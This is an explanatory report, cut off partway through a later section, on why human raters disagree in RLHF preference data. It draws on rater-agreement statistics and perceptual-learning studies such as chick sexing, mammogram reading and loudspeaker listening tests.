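# How Rater Expertise and Perceptual Training Shape Disagreement in Human Preference Data

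## How preference data is made and why raters disagree

Preference data record people's judgements about which of two or more AI outputs is better. Developers use them to train language models on tasks where no automatic check can settle whether an output is good, such as writing a clear explanation. The people who make these judgements, called raters, annotators or labellers, often disagree, and how a developer should treat the disagreement depends on its cause. Experienced raters may notice things that novices miss, raters may want different things from an answer, and any rater may choose differently on a second look.

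Suppose a student asks a chatbot for a short Python function that looks up a customer by name in a database. Answer A has a comment on every line and a friendly explanation underneath, and it builds the database command by pasting the customer's name into the command's text. Answer B is six lines without comments or explanation, and it passes the name to the database separately from the command. Two raters compare the answers, and the dataset records one vote for each. One rater, who has written little code, prefers A because it is easier to follow. The other, a security engineer, prefers B because A has an injection flaw, which may let anyone who types database code in place of a name read or delete the whole table.

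### From a comparison to a trained model

The best-known method for training a model on such votes is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes in four steps. First, raters rank outputs. Where several people judged the same output, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority vote. The developer then fits a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people will rate any given output, and uses its scores to further train the language model.

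Developers commonly buy the comparisons from a vendor. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes a typical small contract worth about half a million dollars. The buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, the data arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer expects to throw away much of the early data while the instructions are still being revised. The rater sees a prompt with two answers and marks a point on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Some scales have a tie in the middle, but the eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work did not, so raters had to choose. Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only the winner. They also try to collect comparisons on outputs from the model they are currently training, so the differences raters have to spot are likely to become finer as the model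 improves.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Every pair within a ranking counts as a comparison, so one ranking yields between 6 and 36 comparisons, and one rater's blind spot can enter the data many times.

To fit the reward model, developers usually rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the formula converts the gap between two scores into a probability:

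P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives it 0.88. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all comparisons.

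The formula has no term for the rater. It gives each answer one score and assumes that everyone's choices vary around the same gap between scores. Suppose that novices choose A nine times in ten and security engineers choose B nine times in ten. In a pool with equal numbers of each, A wins half the comparisons and the best-fitting scores are equal, so the reward model treats the pair as a toss-up even though nearly every rater has a firm view. With four novices to each engineer, A wins 74 percent of the time and the best fit puts r_A about 1.05 above r_B. The insecure code now scores higher solely because the mix of raters changed.

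The single scale also requires preferences to be additive. If answer A scores 1 above B and B scores 1 above C, A must score 2 above C. People who care about both clarity and security don't necessarily choose that way. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists what the one number has to reflect: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the rater's culture and the interface they use.

In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to favour answers that score well. InstructGPT's developers added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, to limit how much training could exploit errors in the reward model. In the running example, a reward model from the novice-heavy pool would push the chatbot towards well-commented code that contains the flaw. Direct preference optimisation,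 a popular alternative, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but its standard form uses the same formula and makes the same assumption.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on two datasets with several labels per pair and examined the predictions on 500 held-out examples from each. The models predicted similar score gaps for pairs that raters disagreed on and pairs they agreed on, even when the training data kept every rater's label instead of the majority label. Some newer models drop the single scale, or estimate how much to trust each rater (see "Learning from raters of unequal skill").

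### Noticing, weighing, answering

To choose between the two database functions, a rater has to notice how they differ, weigh the differences, and give an answer. Two raters can diverge at any of these steps, and for a different reason at each.

The novice and the engineer disagreed because the novice did not notice the injection flaw, not because the novice thought it was unimportant. This is a missed feature, and raters can also miss features that take no expertise to notice. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early Anthropic paper, mentions that its crowdworkers often preferred answers containing dead web links, which anyone can detect by clicking. The researchers had not expected the workers to check facts much, and evidently many did not. So raters can miss a feature because they lack the trained perception to notice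 it or because they don't check.

A second engineer might see the flaw and still vote for A, reasoning that the student will run the code on a laptop with invented customers and needs the explanation more than the protection. The two engineers noticed the same things but applied different standards. When Zhang and colleagues classified the likely reasons for disagreement in contested pairs, matters of taste came up most. Verbosity played a part in 38 percent of cases in one dataset and 44 percent in the other, while factual errors and similar failures played a part in 14 and 24 percent. (A case could have several causes.) The researchers concluded that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than mistakes.

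That conclusion needs some care because the researchers inferred causes from the answers, which do not show what each rater noticed in them. An analyst who knows no database programming would see the running example as a dispute over verbosity and format. Zhang and colleagues note that errors "can be difficult to detect or their impact may be perceived differently", which groups raters who miss an error with raters who notice it but judge it differently.

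Random error can enter at any step, when a rater loses attention, misclicks, or faces a near-tie they might decide differently on another day. The sign of such error is that the same rater may well answer differently when given the same item again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They favoured the same side 68 percent of the time. The rate was 73.9 percent where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6 percent where they had called it slightly better.

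This inconsistency could by itself produce disagreement between raters. If a rater usually prefers one side of each pair and chooses it with probability p, two sessions match with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting that equal to 0.68 gives p = 0.8. Two people with the same usual preferences would then also agree only 68 percent of the time, even if neither had missed anything. The estimate is rough, since it rests on only 75 comparisons and the scale allowed ties, but it suggests that not every split vote reflects a difference between people.

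Random error in this sense may not cancel out when scores are averaged. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that one rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which looks purely random. In a dataset of harm ratings, though, the less consistent half of the raters scored about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half. Weighting all raters equally therefore makes the average more lenient.

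Unclear instructions are a fourth cause of disagreement. A rater asked "Which response is more helpful?" could take it to mean more helpful to a student who is learning or to a company that will deploy the code, and the better answer in the database pair depends on the reading. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each rater may apply their own reading consistently, so repeating the items would not reveal the problem. OpenAI asked InstructGPT raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless," but Coyne notes that this left open whether they should apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of those words. Coyne suggests that such gaps may partly explain low agreement across the field.

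Some evidence supports that suggestion. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed 61.65 percent of the time. With separate questions, agreement rose to 69.00 percent on helpfulness and 66.53 percent on safety. Splitting the question moved the trade-off between the two from the raters to the researchers, who set the balance during training.

Training can contribute to disagreement between experts and novices at more than one step. Years of reviewing code teach an engineer both to notice the pasted-in name and to reject an answer with such a flaw, whatever its other merits. The training vendors give their raters may also affect how they answer. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an open dataset from NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that raters from one vendor clustered on firm verdicts, while raters from another vendor, who handled the non-English prompts,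 clustered around ties. They suspected that the first vendor had trained its raters to judge more strongly, although easier prompts in the non-English set could also explain the pattern. An expert's vote for B may therefore reflect sharper perception, a stricter standard, or both, in addition to random error.

### Seeing a flaw and reporting it

Psychologists have a standard way to separate how well somebody perceives a feature from how willing they are to report it. Give a rater a stack of database functions, some with the injection flaw and some without, and ask of each whether the flaw is there. The hit rate is the share of flawed functions that the rater flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound functions that the rater flags by mistake. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), combines the two:

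d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A rater who flags sound and flawed functions equally often has a d′ of 0, however many they flag. The response criterion captures the other half of the matter, the readiness to report a flaw at all. Its usual measure is c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], and a negative value marks a rater who reports readily. Three invented raters show how the measures come apart:

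| Rater | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Engineer | 0.841 | 0.159 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Wary engineer | 0.977 | 0.500 | 2.0 | −1 |

The novice and the engineer are equally ready to report a flaw and differ only in how well they can tell whether one is there. The two engineers detect flaws equally well, but one flags half of the functions that have no flaw and the other flags about a sixth, so they must disagree on at least 34 percent of those functions. Someone who looked only at their disagreement might conclude that one of them was worse at detecting flaws.

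The response criterion affects whether a rater reports a flaw, while the rater's standards determine how much a flaw counts against an answer once the rater has seen it. An ordinary preference label combines criterion, standards and sensitivity. Computing d′ also requires knowing which answers contain the feature, which preference datasets seldom record.

### Measuring agreement

Most published figures measure how much raters agree, not why. The simplest is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same answer. Two people guessing at random between A and B would agree half the time, so statisticians prefer measures that correct for chance.

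Cohen's kappa does this for two raters who sort items into categories. Take 100 pairs of coding answers. Both raters choose A on 45 pairs and both choose B on 25. On 15 pairs the engineer alone chooses A, and on the remaining 15 the novice alone does. Observed agreement is 0.70. Each rater chose A 60 times, so two people choosing at random in those proportions would agree with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was available:

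κ = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Weighted kappa penalises large differences on a scale more than small ones. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can be used with any number of raters and with missing labels. For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from the items rather than from the raters or error. If the scores have a variance of 8, and real differences between the items account for 4 of that, the ICC is 0.5.

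A low value of any of these measures does not show why the raters disagree. The kappa of 0.375 above could have arisen in several ways. The two raters may have the same tastes, but on 30 pairs the answer both would otherwise prefer has a flaw that only the engineer notices, half the time in A and half the time in B. Alternatively, the novice may notice those flaws too but care more about the comments, which would give the same counts. Or both raters may notice and want the same things, but each departs at random from their shared view on about 18 percent of pairs, which would give the same expected counts of 45, 25, 15 and 15. Telling these explanations apart requires repeated items or extra questions to the raters (see "How to tell random error from missed features and different standards").

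A low kappa does not always mean much disagreement. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should act on remembered preferences, two people checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5 percent of the pairs, but kappa was 0 because almost every verdict was "accept", so the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5 percent.

Coyne argues that what agreement statistics can validate depends on the raters' role. High agreement is a sensible goal when raters stand in for the developer's own judgement or report on facts, such as whether code contains a flaw. When raters are meant to represent a population whose members differ, the developer has no reason to expect agreement, and selecting for it undermines the purpose of asking them.

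### What developers have published

Companies disclose little about how they currently collect preference data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on 100 indicators of openness, and the 13 developers it scored averaged 41 points and tended to do badly on data acquisition. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) defines three indicators for data that people produce, which cover its sources, the instructions to the workers, and the workers' pay, location and protections. None covers raters' qualifications or how often raters agree, so a company could score full marks on all three without disclosing either.

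Anthropic scored zero on all three indicators. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company said that workers on data platforms help through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", and that human-made data come from internal teams and outside vendors. It treated further details as proprietary. The passage on workers reappears almost unchanged in ConductAtlas's copy of the system card for the later Claude Opus 4.8.

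NVIDIA has released much more. Over 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions worked on HelpSteer3-Preference. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed experience as software engineers, and raters of other languages had to be fluent in them. Three to five people judged each pair. The guidelines asked code raters to check whether an answer had enough comments, a criterion that favours A in the running example.

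Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890, far above other figures in the field, but they calculated it after cleaning the data. For each pair, they kept the three labels closest to one another, and they dropped the pair if those three lay more than two points apart. They explained that large gaps suggested the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something important. The filter therefore removes disagreement whether it comes from different standards or from missed features. If one expert spots a flaw that four colleagues overlook, the filter will probably discard that expert's label.

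Agreement is much lower in unfiltered labels. Zhang and colleagues restored the discarded labels in HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, and obtained a weighted kappa of 0.389. HelpSteer2 raters scored each answer separately, so the comparison with 0.890 is not exact. For MultiPref, another open dataset, the weighted kappa was 0.268, and raters diverged on about 39 percent of pairs. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each MultiPref pair has two labels from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. This makes it one of the few datasets where both groups judged the same answers.

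Experts also disagree with one another. For *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, people from the relevant occupation compared documents without knowing who or what had produced them, averaging over an hour per comparison. They agreed 71 percent of the time. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyzed judgments by 186 physicians for HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark, on whether chatbot answers met set criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases. Since 77 percent of all verdicts were passes, chance alone would produce disagreement on about 35 percent, and a rough calculation from the observed and chance rates puts kappa near 0.36.

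Earlier papers from the same companies disclosed more. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI's researchers agreed with their hired raters on 38 percent of sentiment items and 46 percent of summary items. Guessing among the four options would give 25 percent. By 2022 the InstructGPT team had about 40 contractors, chosen partly through a screening test; according to Coyne, agreeing with the researchers less than 75 percent of the time counted against an applicant. These contractors agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, while a separate, unscreened group agreed 77.3 percent of the time. OpenAI did not set this up as a test of screening, but the result does not support the idea that careful selection alone makes raters agree.

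Anthropic took another route in the same year, picking crowdworkers for the quality of their writing in conversations with the model. It expected good writers to be good judges and mostly left them to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Early in the project, about 20 people supplied roughly 80 percent of the data. Agreement between these workers and Anthropic's researchers averaged about 63 percent, which *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes as poor. If the better of the two answers appears equally often on either side, 63 percent agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.26.

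*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper in which raters compared summaries, provides the most informative of the older figures. Raters agreed with one another 72 percent of the time on the training data. When three raters judged the same pair, their majority verdict matched the researchers' 77 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a single rater. If the three had disagreed with the researchers independently, the majority should have matched about 81 percent of the time. The shortfall suggests that raters disagreed with the researchers on some of the same pairs, perhaps because they shared a blind spot or a standard, although inconsistency in the researchers' own labels would also reduce the gain from taking a majority.

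The researchers also disagreed among themselves. They agreed on about 65 percent of the hardest comparisons and 80 percent of the easiest, but on about 95 percent after discussing them. Discussion resolved most of their differences, perhaps because one person pointed out an error the other had missed, because they agreed on what a good summary should do, or because one of them simply gave way.

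## How practice and training change perception

Perceptual learning is a lasting change in what a person can perceive, caused by practice or experience. The definition goes back to the psychologist Eleanor Gibson, who surveyed the subject in 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Learning* (2017) explains what the definition excludes. Eyes adjusting to a dark room don't count because the change soon passes, and laser eye surgery doesn't count because it involves no learning. The most useful exclusion for preference data is a change of taste. The encyclopedia gives the example of a contrarian who stops liking a favourite beer on finding that everyone else likes it, although the beer may taste the same as before. Similarly, a rater who gets tired of comments on every line of code still sees the code the same way but judges it by a different standard.

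Gibson was especially interested in differentiation, in which people learn to tell apart things that once looked the same. Jenkin (2023), in *Perceptual Learning*, describes experiments in which Eleanor and James Gibson had people practice telling similar scribbles apart. People who could not distinguish the scribbles at first learned to do so, even when nobody told them whether their answers were right. On the Gibsons' account, the differences had always been visible, and practice let people pick up information they had not been using. The injection flaw in the database example fits this account, since it is on the page for both raters but only one notices it.

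### Four mechanisms

Goldstone (1998), in *Perceptual Learning*, a review of the field, proposed that perception changes through four mechanisms: attention weighting, stimulus imprinting, differentiation and unitization.

In attention weighting, people learn to attend more to features that have proved useful and less to others. Goldstone taught people to sort squares that varied in two ways, only one of which mattered for the sorting, and then asked them whether two squares were physically identical. They had become better at detecting the kind of difference that mattered for sorting, especially near the boundary between the two categories. Such shifts are not entirely voluntary. After people had practised searching for a letter, it kept catching their attention even when researchers made it a distraction.

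Imprinting builds a detector for a specific thing, or part of a thing, that a person has encountered before. Doctors diagnose a skin disorder more easily when it resembles a case they saw earlier, even if the resemblance is irrelevant to the diagnosis, which suggests that experience could also mislead them.

Researchers have used differentiation, the mechanism the Gibsons proposed, to teach Japanese speakers to distinguish the English sounds /r/ and /l/, which Japanese does not separate. For the skill to carry over to new words and voices, the training apparently had to use natural words from many speakers and give listeners immediate feedback on which word they had heard.

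Unitization, by contrast, joins parts into a whole. Turning a photograph of a dog upside down makes the breed much harder to recognise, but only for dog experts. This is probably because experts take in the whole configuration at once, and inverting the picture disrupts this.

A security engineer might benefit from several of these mechanisms at once. Attention weighting would draw the engineer's eye to places where user input enters a command, and unitization would let the engineer see the quotation marks, plus sign and variable name as a single familiar pattern.

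Exposure alone may not be enough to develop expert perception. X-ray technologists see more images than radiologists do, yet radiologists are better at picking out what matters in the images. Benenti (2024), in *Perceptual Learning and Aesthetic Criticism*, cites this to argue that expert perception usually requires feedback about which category each example belongs to. The Gibsons' scribble experiment shows that people can learn to see differences without feedback, but not that they will learn which differences matter. A rater who has read thousands of chatbot answers without finding out which were wrong is in roughly the same position as the technologists.

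### Chicks and mammograms

Hatcheries that supply egg producers need to separate female chicks from males within hours of hatching, and the visible difference is a bead of tissue the size of a pinhead. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) interviewed five professionals with 18 to 36 years of full-time experience. The professionals reported a best accuracy of over 99 percent at nearly 1,000 birds an hour, and said they had needed two to six years to reach their peak. Another veteran, who had sexed 55 million chicks, circled the place to look on 18 photographs. The researchers then noticed that the bead bulges in males and is flat or concave in females.

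Thirty-six people with no experience sorted the photographs by sex and got 60.5 percent right. Half of the photographs showed males. Some of the participants then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to look and what shape to look for. They scored 84 percent on a second attempt, while the 16 people who received no sheet fell from 59.0 to 54.1 percent. If errors fell evenly on males and females, d′ was about 0.5 before the sheet and about 2 after it. The professionals scored 72 percent on the same photographs.

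The pattern of errors is more informative about disagreement than the averages are. Across the photographs, novices' errors correlated only weakly with professionals' errors before instruction (0.21), but strongly afterward (0.82). The two groups had disagreed largely because the novices didn't know where to look, and one page of instruction removed most of that difference.

Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that their novices, after a minute of instruction, could match professionals at a hatchery. The photographs came from a collection of rare and difficult types, and the professionals couldn't press on the tissue to see how the bead moved. In one picture a female's bead looked convex, and all five professionals got it wrong. According to the interviews, much of the long apprenticeship went into learning extremely rare types, to which the simple rule may not apply. Goldstone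 also questions whether the novices' perception changed. They could already tell round from flat, and may only have learned from the sheet what roundness meant.

Radiologists seem to have a skill that such a sheet could not teach. In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) gave 23 radiologists a glimpse of mammograms, some from women whose scans had been read as normal but who were later found to have breast cancer. The radiologists did better than chance even on images with no visible sign of a tumour. According to *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, a non-expert may learn from the same glimpse only that the picture is a mammogram. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* sets out one hypothesis, that radiologists respond to the texture of the whole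 breast rather than to a particular spot they could circle.

These glimpses are also unreliable. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists saw each image for half a second on two occasions. The median weighted kappa between a radiologist's own two sets of answers was 0.478, and the ICC between radiologists was 0.31. The more accurate radiologists were also more consistent, though none reached the level that the researchers call good. So highly trained people who all have the relevant skill can still disagree, because each applies it with a lot of random error. Half a second is an extreme limit, though, and someone comparing two chatbot answers can reread them.

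### Loudspeakers

Judgments about chicks and mammograms can be right or wrong, but preference data record what people like. The closest classic study of preferences comes from audio engineering. *Differences in Performance and Preference of Trained versus Untrained Listeners* (Olive, 2003) compared 12 trained listeners with 256 untrained ones on the same four loudspeakers over 18 months. The untrained listeners were audio retailers, marketing and sales staff, professional audio reviewers and college students.

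The listeners used four pieces of music to rate each loudspeaker on an 11-point preference scale, according to Olive's later account, *Do Untrained Listeners Prefer the Same Loudspeakers as Trained Listeners?* (2008). The tests were double-blind, and a machine moved each loudspeaker into the same position before it played. Trained and untrained groups ranked the loudspeakers in essentially the same order, but the trained listeners gave lower ratings overall. That difference would count as disagreement in a dataset of scores but not in one that recorded only which loudspeaker each person preferred.

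The groups differed greatly in how clearly their ratings separated the loudspeakers. In *Differences in Performances of Trained Versus Untrained Listeners* (2008), Olive measured this with an F statistic for each listener. F is roughly the variance between a listener's ratings of different loudspeakers divided by the variance within their ratings of each one, so it rises if the listener hears bigger differences or rates more consistently. On average, retailers had 35 percent of the trained listeners' F, reviewers 20 percent, marketing and sales staff 10 percent and students 4 percent. The reviewers' result surprised Olive, given their credentials and years of experience, and it is a reason not to treat a job title as proof of trained perception.

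F is a ratio of variances, so we take its square root to compare how well the two groups separated the loudspeakers. A score of 4 percent means that the students' ratings separated them about a fifth as well as the trained listeners' ratings did, relative to the leftover variation. A rough calculation shows how this could affect preference labels. Suppose that, in the Bradley–Terry formula used for reward models, one loudspeaker leads another by 2 points for a trained listener but by only 0.4 for a student. The trained listener picks the leading loudspeaker 88 percent of the time, and the student picks it 60 percent of the time. The two would disagree on about 42 percent of such comparisons, even though they rank the loudspeakers identically. Two trained listeners would disagree on 21 percent, and two students on 48 percent.

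Averaging can make up for a lack of training. If listeners' errors are independent, F grows roughly in proportion to the number of people pooled, so about 25 students could match one trained listener. This works only because the students' ratings scatter around the same ranking. Pooling ratings from 25 people who all overlook an injection flaw would produce a confident preference for the insecure code.

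It is less clear why the students scored so low. They tended to give all four loudspeakers similar, very high ratings. They may not have heard the differences, or they may have heard them and not minded, and F cannot distinguish between these explanations. Olive speculated that hours of listening to low-quality MP3 files had lowered the students' expectations, which would make their low scores a matter of standards rather than hearing.

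The shared ranking also has limits as evidence. It compares group averages over only four products. The loudspeakers that people liked best had the flattest measured frequency response, while at least one of the others, according to Olive (2008), seriously coloured the sound. Differences that large may be easy to agree on. Harman, the audio company that developed the training, also saves money if a small trained panel can stand in for its customers. The training teaches people to identify and rate defined attributes of sound, and Olive (2009) reports no apparent bias in their preferences as a result. A course that also taught listeners which attributes to value might give a different result.

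### Do experts perceive more, or infer faster?

A trained listener might hear a loudspeaker differently from an untrained one, or might hear the same sound but draw conclusions from it more quickly. The philosopher Kevin Connolly explains in *Do Experts Really Perceive the World Differently from Non-Experts?* that he first favoured the second view but came to accept the first after reading the philosophy, psychology and neuroscience on the subject. Philosophers from different times and places had mostly shared the intuition that learning changes sensory experience itself, and Connolly found that brain research supported this intuition.

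Connolly cites a 2004 experiment in which Furmanski, Schluppeck and Engel trained people to detect a very faint pattern, tilted at 45 degrees, that appeared in one of two 300-millisecond intervals. After training, brain scans showed more activity than before in the primary visual cortex, where the cortex first processes signals from the eyes, but only for the trained tilt. Connolly argues that a change in perception predicts this result and that faster inference does not. Researchers have found similar changes for touch and hearing, and in bird and dog experts looking at pictures of the animals they specialise in.

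Defenders of inference reply that activity in the primary visual cortex need not originate there, because later stages of processing send signals back to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a study in which learning altered this area through the influence of higher areas. But Goldstone cites recordings in which practice at judging directions of motion changed the brain's electrical response within 100 milliseconds of the stimulus, which leaves little time for later stages to form a conclusion and send it back.

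Another objection is that practice may not change the early signals, and the brain may instead learn which of them to rely on. Goldstone describes computer models that reproduce improvements in simple visual tasks this way. People could reasonably call that either better perception or better use of the same perception, so part of the dispute may be about words.

For complex material such as music, philosophers have disagreed about whether knowledge changes perception. Paul Churchland claimed that someone who knows music theory perceives structure in a piece that an untrained listener misses. Jerry Fodor replied that the theorist may just form different beliefs about the same sounds, and that even a real change in hearing could come from listening to a lot of music rather than from knowing the theory. Brain scans of people looking at tilted patterns don't settle this disagreement. Connolly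 acknowledges that the scans also don't show what people experience, and that the reports of experience are anecdotal.

Radiologists provide evidence closer to real expertise. In *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, they did a simple visual detection task after briefly viewing a chest X-ray. A nodule on one side of the X-ray drew their attention to that side, but it had no such effect on untrained people. The nodule was irrelevant to the task, so the radiologists had no reason to think about it deliberately. This suggests that at least part of their skill operates automatically.

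Much of what matters for preference data doesn't depend on which side is right. Experts will have a higher d′ for the features they know, however they detect them. Novices will vote without considering those features, and a reward model will learn from both groups' votes.

The answer affects what written instructions can achieve. If experts draw inferences from things that novices also see, telling novices the rule should pass on much of the skill, as it did with the chicks. If novices cannot yet see the difference, they need practice. Burnston (2021), in *Perceptual Learning, Categorical Perception, and Cognitive Permeation*, argues that instructions can guide learners only in terms of what they already perceive, so they cannot describe the new thing to be learned. That fits a study Goldstone cites, in which tasting experience improved people's ability to tell beers apart but learning more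 beer vocabulary did not.

Because training changes perception, experts may be unable to set it aside completely. If a developer asks a professional editor to judge an answer as an ordinary customer would, the editor can in principle discount their own conclusions, but may be unable to avoid noticing a clumsy phrase.

Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, notes that chick sexers often say they have no idea how they reach a decision. This doesn't settle whether they perceive the answer or infer it, because a well-practised inference could be just as hard to report as a perception. For someone checking labels, the safer conclusion is that a rater who can't explain a vote has not necessarily guessed.

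### What perceptual learning costs

The benefits of perceptual training can be surprisingly narrow. People who practise judging whether two lines are aligned often show no improvement when the lines are turned from horizontal to vertical, and the gain does not fully transfer from the trained eye to the other. Goldstone suggests that learning transfers less when it alters earlier stages of perception. Training with varied examples is slower but improves performance on new material.

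Experience can also make people worse at some tasks. Ransom and Goldstone, in *Bias in perceptual learning*, argue that perception adapts to the distinctions that are useful in the learner's environment, and that this adaptation can become a disadvantage when the environment changes. Someone who has learned to hear two speech sounds as one will struggle with a language that separates them, although practice reduces the difficulty. Similarly, a rater who is good at catching one model's habitual errors might keep looking for them in a newer model that makes different errors.

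Bias can come from the examples a person sees. People tend to recognise faces of their own race as individuals and to categorise other faces by race, and segregation limits which faces they learn from. Categories can also cause bias, since assigning something to a category can make it look more typical of that category than it is. Ransom and Goldstone stress that whether this counts as bias depends on the standard and the environment. A rater pool of English-language editors could be well tuned to one kind of prose and badly tuned to another.

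Experts also miss some things because they are looking for something else. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty radiologists did not report it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it.

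According to *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, none of the novices saw the gorilla either, and skilled basketball players notice a gorilla walking through a basketball game more often than novices do. Both findings count against the common view that expertise causes this blindness. But the same paper argues that expertise can increase it, so the effect may depend on the task. A more ordinary hazard for raters is missing a second problem after finding the first. According to *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, finding one abnormality can make radiologists less likely to notice others, and a code reviewer who spots the injection flaw could miss a second bug below it in the same way.

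Experts may also lose the ability to experience what a novice does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Jenkin's example of an architect whose trained perception of depth prevents them from seeing the illusion in three-dimensional street art. The architect sees the pavement more accurately but misses the effect the artist intended. Similarly, an expert who finds every step of a chatbot's explanation obvious may be a poor judge of whether it is clear to beginners.

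### From images and sounds to prose

Reading depends on perceptual learning from the start. Literate adults see a familiar word as a unit, while beginners see a row of letters. For anything longer than a word, it is hard to say where seeing stops and understanding begins. Philosophers disagree about a similar question for speech. Casey O'Callaghan holds that people who learn a language come to hear its sound patterns but not its meanings. Berit Brogaard holds that they hear the meanings too, and points out that learners come to take in speech in larger chunks. If something like Brogaard's view is true of reading, an experienced editor might perceive a gap in an argument much as a radiologist perceives a nodule. On O'Callaghan's view, training would change only how the editor perceives the surface of the text, and the editor would find the gap through comprehension.

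The findings above probably apply best to surface features, such as stock phrases and repeated sentence patterns. These recur in a recognisable form, so readers can learn to spot them through practice or after someone points out an example. Practice with prose won't help readers spot a factual error, such as a wrong date, if they don't know the correct fact.

The loudspeaker result may not apply to flaws that untrained raters can't perceive. An untrained listener can hear that a loudspeaker is bad without being able to say why, but a student who receives the insecure database function notices nothing wrong, because the code runs. Trained and untrained raters might therefore agree on average about which of two answers reads more smoothly, with the untrained raters being less consistent. On hidden flaws, their averages could differ, and collecting more untrained votes would not close the gap.

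Prose also lacks the independent checks that these studies relied on. They could compare a judgment with the chick's sex or the loudspeaker's frequency response, but no instrument can confirm that a paragraph is stilted. Benenti describes an old disagreement over whether critics who make such a claim are offering an argument or inviting the audience to perceive the work in a certain way. An editor who tells a novice that a paragraph has no rhythm could be doing either. If the novice then changes a vote, we can't tell from the new label whether the novice now hears the problem or has just taken the editor's word for it.

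Experiments on spotting AI-made text and faces can test trained perception more directly because their questions, such as whether a person or a machine wrote a passage, have right answers even when the signs are subtle (see "Whether trained raters notice features of AI output that novices miss").

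## Whether trained raters notice features of AI output that novices miss

Asking people to spot AI-written text is a useful test of what they notice, because the material is close to what raters see at work and, unlike preferences, the answers can be marked right or wrong. Researchers can mix machine-written articles with human ones, ask people to sort them, and calculate hit rates, false-alarm rates and d′.

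The test doesn't show whether readers who recognise machine-written prose object to it, or whether they notice when an answer is wrong. Low scores can also have different causes. Readers who score at chance may perceive no difference between human and machine text, but those who reliably score below chance must be perceiving some difference and misinterpreting it, since guessing would get half the answers right.

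Most people score close to chance when judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of readers' suspicions in Amazon reviews, summarises six experiments in which 4,600 people judged self-descriptions and were right 50 to 52 percent of the time. In another experiment, training raised accuracy only to about 55 percent. With poems, readers were right 46.6 percent of the time, and they rated the AI's poems higher than the human ones for rhythm and beauty.

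### People who edit AI text

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, looked for people who do much better. They took 150 articles from eight American publications, including National Geographic and the Wall Street Journal, and had a language model write a counterpart to each from its title, subtitle and approximate length. Raters read the 300 articles in batches of 60, half of them human-written. For each article, they judged whether a human or a model had written it, said how sure they were, highlighted clues, and explained their decision in a paragraph. They were never told which answers were wrong.

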